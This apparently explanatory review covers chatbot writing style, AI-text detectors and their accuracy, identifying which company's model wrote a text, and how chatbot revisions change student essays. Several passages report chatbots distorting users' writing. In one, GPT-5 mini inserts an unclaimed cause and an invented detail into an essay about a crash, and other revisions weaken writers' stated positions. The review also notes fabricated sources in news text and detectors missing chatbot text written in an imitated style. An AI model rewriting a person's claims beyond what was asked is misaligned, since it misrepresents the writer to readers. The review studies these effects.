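The chatbots wrote tidier stories than the human authors did, with fewer jumps in time and endings that more often brought understanding or acceptance. A chatbot's mystery was more likely to start with the first clue and end with the solution, while a human's might open at the funeral and work backward. GPT tended to use gossip as a plot device and Claude tended to write quiet endings, but all five models were closer to one another than any of them was to the human authors.

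A classifier that used features of narrative but not of style scored 93.2 out of 100 at separating human from chatbot stories (macro-F1, which gives both classes equal weight). Editing out clichés and overwritten prose in 278 Gemini stories lowered the score on those stories only from 95.5 to 93.9, because the editing left the plots unchanged.

The human stories in this comparison had been selected for publication and probably edited, while the chatbots wrote theirs directly from a prompt. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the difference between professional fiction and first drafts. The prompts may also have shaped the results. For example, if a prompt specifies a grieving widow in a coastal town, five models writing about one is not evidence of convergence. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026) identifies which features a prompt already determines,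 so that researchers can set them aside.

*StoryScope* includes no base models or training stages, so it can't link the tidy plots to preference training. Raters who read quickly might well favor stories that state their point and resolve everything, much as they favor answers that are easy to follow. The same data could help test this by checking whether base models also explain their themes and whether raters choose stories that do.

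## How detectors pick up the aligned style

A *detector* is software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. It gives the text a score and flags it if the score passes a threshold. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often use AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%.

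Detectors score text mainly by measuring how predictable it is, learning from labeled examples, or using a reward model.

### Predictability

Language models mostly pick likely words, so a text full of likely words may come from one. To check, a detector runs the text through a language model and records the probability of each word that actually appears. Here are two invented continuations of "Regular exercise", treating each word as one token:

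| Continuation | Probability of each word | Product | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "can improve your mood" | 0.4, 0.25, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.01 | 3.2 |
| "bores my uncle senseless" | 0.001, 0.05, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.00000001 | 100 |

*Perplexity* turns the probabilities of n words into one number:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A perplexity of 100 means that the words were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 100 equally likely ones. A detector with a threshold of 20 would flag the sentence about mood, but plenty of people must have written that sentence, and four words are far too few to tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote them.

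Perplexity also depends on the subject, since a fire-safety notice is predictable whoever writes it. Fast-DetectGPT, a free detector, therefore compares each word's probability with those of the alternatives at the same point in the text. If the model assigns 5% to each of 20 words, any of them is exactly as probable as expected. If it assigns 90% to one word and 5% to each of two others, words drawn from the model would have an average log-probability of −0.39, so a 5% word, at −3.00, falls 2.6 below expectation. Fast-DetectGPT adds up these differences and scales the total by how much it would normally vary, and a high result suggests that a machine wrote the text.

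Some detectors also use *burstiness*, how much the surprise varies through the text. Three sentences with surprise levels of 3, 3 and 3 have the same average as three with 1, 2 and 6, but the uneven set is more typical of a person. According to the research group Epoch AI, the commercial detector GPTZero relies on both perplexity and burstiness.

### Labeled examples

Training a detector starts with a large collection of texts labeled as human or AI. A neural network predicts each label, and an algorithm adjusts the network to reduce its errors. Developers don't specify which features the network should use, so it can use vocabulary, grammar, layout or anything else that separates the two groups.

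Pangram is a commercial detector of this kind. According to Pangram Labs (2026), version 3.1 needs at least 75 words of text. It splits the text into windows and gives each one a score from 0 to 1 and one of four labels, from "Human-Written" to "AI-Generated". The company also trains the detector repeatedly on difficult human texts to reduce false positives.

A trained detector may not work on other kinds of text. In *ReMoDetect*, Lee, Tack and Shin (2024) tested an older detector trained on GPT-3.5's answers to questions. Its AUROC was 99.8% on answers of that kind and 96.7% on Claude 3's answers to similar questions, but only 24.1% on Claude 3's stories. A score so far below 50% means the detector usually rated the human story as more machine-like than Claude's.

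### A reward model as a detector

RLHF trains a chatbot to score well on a reward model, so the chatbot's text might score higher than a person's. Lee, Tack and Shin tested this with a small public reward model, which they did not train further. Its scores separated GPT-4's stories from human ones with an AUROC of 92.8%, better than a simple predictability score (85.5%) but worse than Fast-DetectGPT (96.1%). Other public reward models also scored AI text higher than human text. The separation was clearer for essays and stories than for biomedical writing by experts.

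This is fairly direct evidence that aligned text has more of what reward models score highly, but a reward model alone makes a poor detector. Its AUROC for GPT-4 averaged 79.0% across stories, news and biomedical text. At a 1% false positive rate, it detected only 16.7% of the AI texts.

ReMoDetect improves on this with more training. The reward model learns to score ChatGPT's answers above human answers to the same questions, while its scores on the original preference data stay roughly the same. It also learns to give intermediate scores to human texts that a chatbot has partly rewritten. The extra training raised the average AUROC to 97.9% and the share of AI texts caught to 77.0%. However, it uses labeled human and AI text, so the improved version is also an ordinary trained detector, and its success is weaker evidence about the role of preferences.

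ReMoDetect also recognized text from an OLMo model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, with AUROCs of 94% to 99%. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model learns human preferences indirectly from the example answers used in fine-tuning. The detector may equally have learned a style that both kinds of training produce. A high score therefore does not show that a text came from a preference-trained model.

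### What the leading detectors respond to

A detector that separates chatbot text from human text could be recognizing machine writing in general or only the style that post-training adds. Matched continuations can distinguish these possibilities, because a base model's text is also machine-written but comes from a model without post-training.

Anand and colleagues ran seven detectors on aligned and base models' continuations of essays, news, fiction, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the aligned models' texts and 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively. The texts were similar in length, so length can't explain the difference. The team also filtered out degenerate base-model texts and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 help choose among the rest, so gibberish can't explain it either.

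Some of the gap arose because the two kinds of model had received different prompts. When the team gave both versions of three models the same raw text, detectors still flagged the aligned version's output more often, by 31 percentage points for Qwen2.5 7B, 51 for Llama 3.1 8B and 90 for Gemma 2 9B.

The comparison with older writing also pointed to post-training. The drop in matching word runs seen in scientific abstracts occurred in the other four genres too. In news, the average run was 11.7 words in human text, 7.8 in the base models' text and 5.3 in the aligned models' text. In fiction, the share of words in matching runs of ten or more words was 68% in human text, 26% in the base models' text and 12% in the aligned models' text. The average run shortened least between base and aligned models in opinion pieces (5.1 to 4.8 words), probably because the collection contained fewer texts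 from the same source. Low overlap alone does not make writing sound artificial, since an original human writer would also score low.

Fast-DetectGPT was the only detector that did not flag aligned text more often than base text. Anand and colleagues considered it unreliable because it also flagged more human text. The result may also reflect that Fast-DetectGPT measures how predictable text is, and base models' text can be predictable too. But this can't fully explain the result, because Binoculars also relies on language models' predictions and did flag aligned text more often.

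The most accurate detectors generally showed the widest gap in detection between base and aligned text, partly because accuracy was measured by how well they told aligned text from human text. A detector could therefore rank first without recognizing any base text. Anand and colleagues also linked part of the detectable style to the models' internal activity.

The leading detectors respond largely to post-trained style, not to machine origin. Pangram flags essays that resemble chatbot writing, so it can miss an essay written by a base model. This rarely matters in practice, because hardly anyone drafts essays with a base model.

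Text from base models contains detectable patterns. Reinhart and colleagues could usually separate it from human writing by its grammar. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) presents DivEye, a detector based on how the predictability of words varies through a text. It was 97.33% accurate on the Olmo 3 7B base model and 100% accurate on versions trained with DPO or for reasoning. The test used 600 texts from eight versions of the model, so if each version supplied 75, the difference is two texts. Commercial detectors probably miss base text because their makers train them on text from the chatbots people use.

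Chatbot text is also harder to detect when it imitates someone else's style. Epoch AI had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write blog posts, fiction and scientific passages, then tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors. The detectors almost never missed text written in response to a plain request. When the models wrote on the same topics in a particular author's style, Pangram missed 10% of the passages, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. The detectors missed 24% to 29% of the scientific writing in these styles, but only 1% to 5% of the fiction.

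Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" as a miss. Counting it as a catch would lower the miss rates to 6% for Pangram and 9% for GPTZero. The detectors still caught most of the imitations, so asking a chatbot for another style removes only part of its own. All five detectors that Lee and colleagues compared also became less accurate when another model rephrased the AI texts.

### Does RLHF make text easier to detect?

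Anand and colleagues' main result covers post-training as a whole. Xu and Zubiaga (2025) tested its stages separately in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability of LLM-Generated Texts*, using versions of Llama 7B, a base model from 2023. One set of versions was trained to answer technical questions and another to follow everyday instructions. The table gives each detector's AUROC.

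| Task | Detector | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Fast-DetectGPT | 68% | 80% | 91% |
| Following instructions | GPTZero | 59% | 70% | 81% |
| Answering questions | Fast-DetectGPT | 91% | 89% | 84% |
| Answering questions | GPTZero | 71% | 82% | 72% |

Xu and Zubiaga conclude that RLHF tends to make text easier to detect, but their results show this for only one of the two tasks. On the other, answering technical questions, both detectors did worse after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning. Each test used only 100 AI texts and 100 human ones, so the smaller changes could be due to chance.

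The source of the training data may explain the difference between the tasks. For instructions, an OpenAI model wrote the example answers, and other models simulated human preferences. For technical questions, people on Stack Exchange wrote the answers and voted on them. The text became steadily easier to detect only where models had supplied the training data, which fits Xu and Zubiaga's suggestion that such data passes on machine-like patterns. But the technical answers also contained code, which may have made GPTZero less accurate.

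Length is another likely cause. When asked which soil suits a cactus, the base model answered, "Sandy soil is suitable for cactus." The RLHF version wrote a paragraph that also covered watering and sunlight. Both detectors generally did better on longer answers, so some of the rise on instructions may come from length alone. The human texts in that test were also experts' answers to biomedical questions, so the detectors may partly have been picking up differences in subject.

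### What experienced readers notice

People can learn to recognize chatbot writing too. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, had readers judge nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American publications, and a chatbot wrote the other half to the same headlines. Four readers who didn't use chatbots for writing judged the first 60 articles. They caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing, but they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average.

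Five readers who often used chatbots for writing judged whether each of 300 articles was written by a human or by AI, without training or feedback. Their majority vote was wrong about only one article, even though 60 of the AI articles had been rewritten to hide their origin. The team had recruited four of the five because their backgrounds resembled that of an early top performer, so the result shows that some readers can be this accurate but doesn't establish how common such readers are.

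The experienced readers most often pointed to particular words, such as *vibrant*, *crucial* and *testament*. They also noticed formulaic sentences, vague optimistic endings and a lack of originality. With articles by o1-pro, a reasoning model from OpenAI, they paid more attention to signs of a human author, such as repeating *says* where the chatbot tended to use *notes* or *explains*.

Inexperienced readers treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, while experienced readers knew which fancy words chatbots favor. The inexperienced readers also expected people to write more grammatically than chatbots, although people make more errors, and wrongly took a neutral tone as a sign of AI.

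Even an experienced reader can be unreliable alone. One of the five caught only 5 of the 30 unaltered o1-pro articles because they relied too much on informality as a sign of human writing. Another relied heavily on typical chatbot vocabulary but didn't know the words Claude tends to use. In the round with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this reader missed 20% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 30% of the human ones. These readers seem to have learned the aligned style from using chatbots, although nobody tested them on text from base models.

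Chatbots were poor at detecting AI-generated text at the time. Russell and colleagues gave GPT-4o a guide compiled from the experienced readers' explanations, and at best it caught 78% of the AI articles while wrongly flagging 10.7% of the human ones.

Language models have since caught up with the best detectors. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on 36,427 documents with a simple prompt and no examples. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts, the same as Pangram 4.1, and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts in English.

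Unlike most detectors, a chatbot can also explain its verdict. The explanations mention features such as hedged claims and explicit morals, but some rely on evidence other than style. Claude Opus 5.5's explanations sometimes cited a date before 2022 as proof that a text was human. When they did so for texts in which a model had put a person's ideas into words, its accuracy on who wrote the prose fell from 80% to 35%. Dates seldom seem to decide the verdict, though. Changing every year to 2026 in 190 documents altered at most four of Opus 5.5's verdicts on the prose.

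### Telling one chatbot from another

Chatbots share many habits, but each also has its own. In Scientific American's *Each AI Chatbot Has Its Own Distinctive Writing Style*, the linguist Karolina Rudnicka reports that in hundreds of short texts about diabetes, ChatGPT wrote *glucose* more than twice as often as *sugar*, and Gemini did the reverse.

Rudnicka also compared the texts using Burrows's Delta, a standard way of attributing authorship from the frequencies of common words. A smaller distance means a closer match. A sample of ChatGPT's texts was 0.92 from the full ChatGPT set and 1.49 from the Gemini set. (The full set included the sample, so the match looks slightly closer than it should.)

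A classifier trained on enough examples can tell several chatbots apart almost perfectly. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained one on 10,000 answers from each of five chatbots, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It identified the right chatbot for 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% for random guessing. Using only the first token of each answer still gave about 50% accuracy, because chatbots tend to start their answers in characteristic ways, such as ChatGPT's "Certainly!"

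Shuffling the words within each answer barely reduced the accuracy, which suggests that much of the signal lies in a chatbot's choice of words rather than their order. Formatting matters less, since asking four open models for plain text without lists or bold type lowered accuracy only from 96.3% to 91.4%.

These results are compatible with the finding that different chatbots give similar answers. Two chatbots can both compare time to a river and still differ in small habits that recur in every answer, and a classifier can tell them apart by those habits alone. Post-training may add to those differences. The classifier was 87.3% accurate on the base versions of the four open models and 96.3% accurate on the aligned versions. But Sun and colleagues had the base models continue web text and the aligned models answer chat prompts, so the difference in prompts could account for some of the gap.

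Recent chatbots can often identify the company behind a text without seeing any labeled examples. Desai and colleagues gave them stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for about 98% or more of the texts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their explanations describe the three companies' styles in similar terms:

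| Company | Habits the models cited |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | hedged claims, aphorisms, admitting gaps in the evidence, no comma before "and" in a list |
| Anthropic | dry wit, fair treatment of opposing views, quiet endings, spaces around dashes |
| Google | stacked adjectives, intensifiers, clichés, invented sources and quotations in news |

These descriptions compare chatbots with one another, so OpenAI's hedging here doesn't contradict the finding that GPT-4's essays hedged less than students'. The explanations may also leave out cues that the models used.

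The models found texts from the other eight companies much harder to identify. Fable 5.2 named the right company for 35% of them, and the other models did worse. All three of the strongest judges attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. Even if models name a famous company when they don't recognize a text, that wouldn't fully explain the Kimi result. Fable 5.2 had correctly named Moonshot for 93% of the texts by Kimi K2.5, an earlier version, and all three judges found Claude's dry wit in K3's writing. This fits Anthropic's reports that Moonshot and Zhipu trained models on Claude's output, though resemblance alone can't prove it.

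Naming the exact model is harder still. Fable 5.2 correctly identified the model for 64% of the texts from three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. For the 2026 texts, it usually named an older model from the same company, probably because its training data included little or no writing by the new ones.

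## What changes when a chatbot revises an essay

A student who asks a chatbot to revise a draft has already decided what to say, but the revision may change the meaning. In an invented example, the draft has one grammatical error.

| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Draft | "My uncle had a stroke while driving, and no computer would of pulled over as calmly as he did." |
| Corrected | "My uncle had a stroke while driving, and no computer would have pulled over as calmly as he did." |
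| Revised in a typical chatbot style | "While human drivers can respond effectively to medical emergencies, autonomous vehicles may offer comparable or even greater reliability." |

The last version is grammatical, but it omits the uncle and turns a claim that a person beats a computer into a cautious suggestion that the computer may be better. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in essays that people wrote with a chatbot's help and in finished drafts that chatbots revised.

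### Writing with a chatbot at hand

Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay answering "Does money lead to happiness?" Forty-five wrote without AI, and 55 could use a chatbot as much as they liked. Some of the second group ignored the chatbot or used it lightly, mostly for information and advice, while others relied on it heavily. The researchers sorted people into light and heavy users before analyzing the results, based on their chat transcripts, their essays and their own estimates of how much they had used it.

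GPT-4o then classified each essay as yes, no or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people without a chatbot. This is a relative increase, so a neutral share of 40% without a chatbot would correspond to about 68% among heavy users. The difference is statistically significant, although the paper reports a p-value of 0.017 in one place and an upper limit of 0.036 in another.

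Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that these essays fail to convey what their users actually think. The experiment can't establish that, because the questionnaire before the task asked about AI and writing but not about money. Access to the chatbot was random, but people chose how heavily to use it, and those without a firm opinion may have used it more. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this self-selection.

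An essay can end up neutral without the chatbot overriding the user's views, as one transcript shows. The user asked for an "objective" opening, then a more subjective passage, then a conclusion, but never said what they thought. The essay cited a famous study of income and happiness, called happiness a "tapestry" and concluded that its relationship with income was "multifaceted". The chatbot had no user opinion to preserve, so it gave the kind of neutral answer that chatbots often give to divisive questions.

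Heavy users felt their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote without a chatbot felt theirs were. The reported test statistics imply gaps of about 1.4 standard deviations for voice and 0.5 for creativity. Yet both groups were about equally satisfied with their essays and reported similar levels of struggle in writing them. This matters for preference training because a satisfied user may click thumbs-up on an essay that doesn't sound like them, without the click recording that loss.

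The essays also became less personal. Compared with essays written without AI, heavy users' essays had about half as many pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives. They relied more on statistics and expert opinion and less on the writer's own experience.

Light users' essays and ratings resembled those of people without a chatbot, so having one available did not by itself flatten the writing. But light and heavy use were hard to separate. One light user pasted in a draft, asked how to make it clearer and adopted the chatbot's suggested opening word for word.

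People may be more careful when their professional reputation is at stake, so the team also examined 18,000 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, an AI conference that forbids reviewers to generate reviews with AI. Each paper in the sample had one review that Pangram classified as human and one as AI-generated. The AI reviews gave an average score of 4.43, which is 0.3 points, or about 7%, higher than the human average of 4.13, although the abstract describes the difference as a full point. Human reviews also complained about unclear writing more than twice as often as AI reviews. Some of the gap may come from the reviewers, since someone who has a chatbot write a review may also be less critical.

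### Revising a finished draft

Asking a chatbot to edit a finished draft seems safer than asking it to write one. Abdulhai and colleagues tested this on 86 essays about self-driving cars that researchers had collected in 2021, before ChatGPT. The writers had revised their own drafts after expert feedback. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model revised the same first drafts, with and without that feedback, so the team could compare each chatbot's revision with a human one.

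The chatbots received five kinds of instruction: revise the essay, rewrite it at a similar length, revise it for grammar, finish it from the first paragraph, or expand it. The paper calls the second a "minimal" edit, but its prompt used the words "Rewrite this essay", so large changes are not surprising. The last two required new content. The general and grammar revisions are therefore the fairest tests of whether a chatbot preserves the writer's meaning.

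When asked for a general revision, the chatbots cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and used 57% to 90% more adjectives. The human writers usually changed the rate of any part of speech by less than 5%. The chatbots also increased positive words by 37% to 54% and negative words by 24% to 38%. The increase in both suggests that some of the apparent emotion came from denser prose, because a text with fewer pronouns and articles has room for more words of other kinds.

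One essay opened with a car crash that injured a group of the writer's roommate's friends, then listed tiredness, distraction and alcohol as things that can affect drivers in general. When asked for a general revision, GPT-5 mini wrote that "impaired driving judgment" had helped cause this particular crash, which the writer had not claimed. When asked to expand the essay, it described the trip as "laughing, distracted, in a rush", as if the writer had been in the car, when she had been waiting for the friends to arrive.

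The grammar revision changed less of this essay, but it still changed claims. The writer said that self-driving cars would help the environment because they would be electric, and GPT-5 mini changed this to say that they would help if they were electric. This may improve the argument, but it goes beyond correcting grammar. The model also added a closing sentence that weighed the benefits against the risks, but it kept the writer's statement that she would not buy such a car.

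Abdulhai and colleagues say that the revisions pushed essays towards supporting self-driving cars, but the published examples are mixed. GPT-5 mini's general revision of the crash essay explicitly supported continued development of the technology, while the writer argued against its widespread use in their own revision. Another writer's essay opposed self-driving cars and remained firmly opposed after GPT-5 mini's general revision.

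### Measuring a change in meaning

To measure changes across all 86 essays, the team turned each draft and each revision into an embedding. The change in an essay is the difference between the two:

shift = embedding of the revision − embedding of the draft

An embedding has too many numbers to plot, so the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. They kept the top two and drew an arrow from each draft to its revision. A long arrow means a large change, and arrows pointing the same way mean different essays changed in similar ways. The human writers' arrows were short and pointed in many directions, while the chatbots' arrows for general revisions were longer and mostly pointed the same way.

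The parallel arrows show that the essays moved in the same direction. The team also treats them as evidence that the essays became more alike, but that doesn't follow. Suppose one draft is at (0.1, 0.4) on the plot and another at (0.2, −0.3). If a chatbot moves both 0.3 to the right, they end up as far apart as before. To show that essays became more alike, researchers have to measure whether the distances between them shrank.

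The size of the shift depended heavily on the instruction. These figures come from one embedding model, without expert feedback:

| Chatbot | Revise for grammar | Rewrite at a similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.039 | 0.347 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.051 | 0.240 |

When asked only to fix the grammar, Gemini moved the essays about a ninth as far as when asked to rewrite them, and GPT-5 mini moved them about a fifth as far. Adding expert feedback to the grammar request roughly tripled the shift as measured with another embedding model, from 0.012 to 0.033 for Gemini and from 0.013 to 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. Feedback on an argument often asks for changes in content, so a chatbot also told to fix the grammar has conflicting instructions. The paper's claim that grammar edits change meaning is correct, but its strongest evidence comes from requests that included feedback, not from simple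 requests to proofread.

Embeddings can also miss important changes. "I would buy one" and "I would not buy one" have opposite meanings but may have similar embeddings, because they share a topic and nearly all their words. The false detail about impaired driving changes what an essay says about real people without changing its subject much. Conversely, more formal wording or extra length can move an embedding even if every claim stays the same. Checking whether a revision is faithful therefore requires comparing its claims with the draft's, which a student can do by reading the two side by side.

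### Similar content, less varied style

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, reached a more reassuring conclusion about meaning. Most of their more than 880,000 texts come from tracking online writing over time. The evidence on rewriting style comes from 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts, all from before ChatGPT. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrote them under neutral instructions, such as to rephrase the text or improve its syntax and grammar.

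Across these and other collections, 87% of the rewrites had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with their originals. Four members of the team compared 20 Reddit stories with their rewrites and gave the pairs an average similarity rating of 2.97 out of 3, where 3 means only minor differences in the information.

The team then gave each text a complexity score, the average of five measures. Four concern vocabulary, including the share of distinct words and the number of words that appear only once. The fifth is the average distance between grammatically linked words. After rewriting, the variance of these scores, a measure of how widely they are spread, fell by 21% to 50%. The standard deviation, which is on the same scale as the scores, fell by about 11% to 29%.

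Variance fell in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, text type and instruction in the main results. The exception was Llama 3 correcting the syntax and grammar of abstracts, where variance rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111, though the increase could be due to chance. Text length may explain some of the decline. Longer texts repeat more words, so if the rewrites were closer in length, their scores would also be closer. Still, Sourati and colleagues measured variation among texts directly, so their experiment is better evidence of convergence than the parallel arrows.

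The two teams' findings about meaning conflict less than they seem to. If embeddings have a length of 1, as is common, simple geometry links cosine similarity to distance:

distance = √(2 − 2 × similarity)

A similarity of 0.95 corresponds to a shift of √0.1, or about 0.32, which is close to the 0.347 for Gemini's rewrites that Abdulhai and colleagues regard as large. The comparison is rough because the teams used different embedding models and the arrows show only two dimensions. Still, the same rewrite could count as "meaning preserved" in one study and as a large shift in the other.

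The tasks also differed. A short story or an abstract rarely has a position that a rewrite can weaken, while an essay about self-driving cars usually does. Many of the instructions in the rewriting experiment included a requirement to keep the meaning. A chatbot can keep an essay's subject and most of its content and still change how firmly the writer supports a claim.

Sourati and colleagues found that variance in complexity also declined outside the experiment, in Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts written after ChatGPT's release. In the stories and abstracts, higher estimated AI use predicted later declines. The abstracts were growing more alike before ChatGPT, so chatbots are not the only cause.

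### Losing signs of the writer

People's word choices give weak clues about who they are, and rewriting makes many of those clues weaker. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to guess traits such as age, political party and personality from people's original texts, then tested the classifiers on rewritten versions. The score for guessing political party from speeches in Congress fell from 0.664 to 0.591, where random guessing would score 0.490. For age group, it fell from 0.351 to 0.260, barely above the 0.244 expected by chance.

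After a chatbot rewrote the texts, the classifiers more often mistook the authors for people who were older, male, Democratic and less empathetic. This is weak evidence that chatbots write like older Democratic men, because the classifiers had learned only from original texts, and unfamiliar wording can push a classifier towards one answer for reasons unrelated to the trait.

Some of the clues that the team describes as lost hardly changed when the chatbot rewrote the essays. The correlation between extraversion and pronoun use fell only from 0.064 to 0.055, but it was no longer statistically significant. The gender difference in the use of negative emotion words shrank much more, from 0.25 standard deviations to 0.09.

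Telling a chatbot about the writer does not seem to make its style much more like the writer's. *Poor Alignment and Steerability of Large Language Models* (2025) compared admission essays by about 30,000 applicants to a selective university with essays generated by language models. Some prompts gave only the essay question, while others also described the applicant's background. Adding the background barely changed the style, and the two kinds of AI essay were closer to each other than to the applicants' essays.

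The default style may also suggest a particular social background. In *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (2025), a classifier trained on applicants' essays predicted that 74% to 90% of AI essays came from students with college-educated parents, compared with about half of the real applicants. Another predicted that 60% to 95% came from private-school students, although 85% of the real applicants had attended public high schools. But a classifier for grades placed 85% of GPT-3.5's essays and 93% of Claude 3 Haiku's in the lower half by grades.

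These models wrote whole essays from a prompt, so the results don't show what happens when a chatbot revises an applicant's own draft. They do suggest that adding "I'm the first in my family to go to college" to a prompt is a poor way to make generated text sound like the applicant. A draft shows much more of the person's voice than a statement like that does, though chatbots often edit it out.

Suggestions that appear while a person types can also change cultural details. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, had 118 people in India and the United States complete writing tasks about their own cultures, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved Indian participants towards Western styles, in both what they wrote about and how they described it. The paper illustrates the risk with someone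 naming Sylvester Stallone as their favorite celebrity. Indian participants' writing changed more than Americans' did, but they gained less efficiency from the suggestions.

### Is preference alignment responsible?

The revision studies tested only finished chatbots, not base models, so any link to preference alignment is an inference. Base models would be hard to compare anyway, because they might continue a draft instead of revising it. Two teams have proposed explanations but did not test them. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that training a model to please many people, without learning what each one wants, favors broadly persuasive text over text that is faithful to one writer. Sourati and colleagues also blame pretraining, because it rewards a model for predicting common patterns.

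An earlier experiment did include a base model, but it tested suggestions made during writing rather than revision. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, hired 38 experienced writers to produce 300 short argumentative essays. Each writer wrote one essay alone, one with suggestions from the base model GPT-3 and one with suggestions from InstructGPT, and some repeated the set. Writers accepted about 70% of the suggestions from each model, and each model supplied roughly a third of the text in the essays written with it.

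The researchers summarized each essay as a list of key points and measured how much these lists overlapped between essays on the same topic. The average overlap was 0.154 for essays written alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the InstructGPT essays were significantly more alike than those written alone, and the parts that people wrote themselves were no less varied. The increase was small, about 8%, but it can't be a general result of accepting machine suggestions, because the writers used just as many from GPT-3.

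This makes it fairly likely that post-training contributes to the convergence in revised essays. The revisions also make the prose denser and less personal, which resembles the difference in style between aligned and base models. The evidence that preference alignment in particular contributes is much weaker, because InstructGPT had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, and either stage could have narrowed its suggestions. A better test would give the same 86 drafts to versions of Tülu 3 or Olmo 3 saved after supervised fine-tuning and after DPO. Both versions can follow a request to revise, so any extra loss of the writer's meaning or voice after DPO would be much easier to attribute to preference training.

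## How student writing has changed since 2022

Many teachers have kept coursework from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so researchers can compare old and new answers to the same assignment. The comparison shows how writing has changed in ordinary classes, but researchers usually don't know which students used a chatbot.

The most thorough example is *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (Colando, Franke and colleagues, 2026). The team collected 1,619 reports written between spring 2021 and fall 2025 for an introductory statistics course at Carnegie Mellon University. Throughout this period, students picked one of the same four datasets, such as hourly bike rentals around Washington, built a regression model and wrote up the results. The team compared 691 reports from 2021 and 2022 with 758 from 2024 and 2025, and treated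 2023 as a transition year.

They also used 278 applied statistics articles written by experts, from 2018 to 2022, and 4,908 texts generated by GPT-4o, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The chatbot texts are matched continuations of journal articles, from the collection that Reinhart and colleagues built.

### Placing the reports on a map

The team measured 66 Biber features in every text and combined them using *linear discriminant analysis* (LDA), which gives each feature a weight and adds up the weighted rates:

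score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₆x₆₆

LDA picks the weights that put the groups' average scores as far apart as possible, relative to the spread within each group. Suppose chatbots use more participles than students and fewer first-person pronouns, each by two standard deviations. Either feature alone would sort about 84% of texts correctly. If the two vary independently within each group, subtracting the pronoun score from the participle score doubles the gap between the averages from 2 to 4 but raises the standard deviation only from 1 to about 1.4. The averages are then about 2.8 standard deviations apart, and the combined score sorts about 92% of texts correctly.

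LDA separates three groups using two scores, so each text can be plotted as a point in two dimensions. Colando and colleagues fitted LDA to the older student reports, the expert articles and the chatbot texts, then plotted the newer student reports on the same axes. They had held back a quarter of the texts from the three groups for testing, and LDA classified 99.46% of these correctly. Always guessing "chatbot" would have been right 83% of the time, because chatbots wrote most of the texts, but LDA also did well on the smaller groups, misclassifying five of 170 student reports and one of 73 expert articles.

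The newer student reports moved towards both the chatbots and the experts. Very few looked entirely like either. These features changed most:

| Feature | Change in the average, in standard deviations | Group it is typical of |
|---|---|---|
| Present participles | +0.93 | chatbots |
| Word length | +0.89 | chatbots |
| Adjectives before nouns | +0.50 | chatbots |
| Nominalizations | +0.41 | chatbots |
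| *Be* as the main verb | −0.31 | experts |
| First-person pronouns | −0.28 | earlier students |
| "There is" and "there are" | −0.27 | earlier students |
| Agentless passives | −0.23 | experts |

If the rates follow a bell curve, the average newer report uses participles more often than about 82% of the older ones. Llama overused participial clauses and nominalizations only after post-training, so the students seem to have moved towards the style of post-trained models in particular.

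The reports became more expert-like even though the most typical expert features declined. Experts and chatbots both tend to use fewer first-person pronouns and "there are" clauses than students do, so a report that drops them moves closer to both. Colando and colleagues suspect that the resemblance to experts is a side effect of picking up chatbot features.

### Verbs and sections

The team listed the 50 verbs that each chatbot used most, 97 different verbs in all. Thirty-nine became significantly more common in student reports and four became less common. *Enhance* rose from 14 uses to 122, a 7.6-fold increase after adjusting for the roughly 15% more text in the newer reports. *Underscore* went from no uses to 35, one of which described a model as "underscored by an F-test". *Suggest* became more than five times as common, but this is weaker evidence of a style produced by post-training,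 since Juzek and colleagues found that base models overuse it too.

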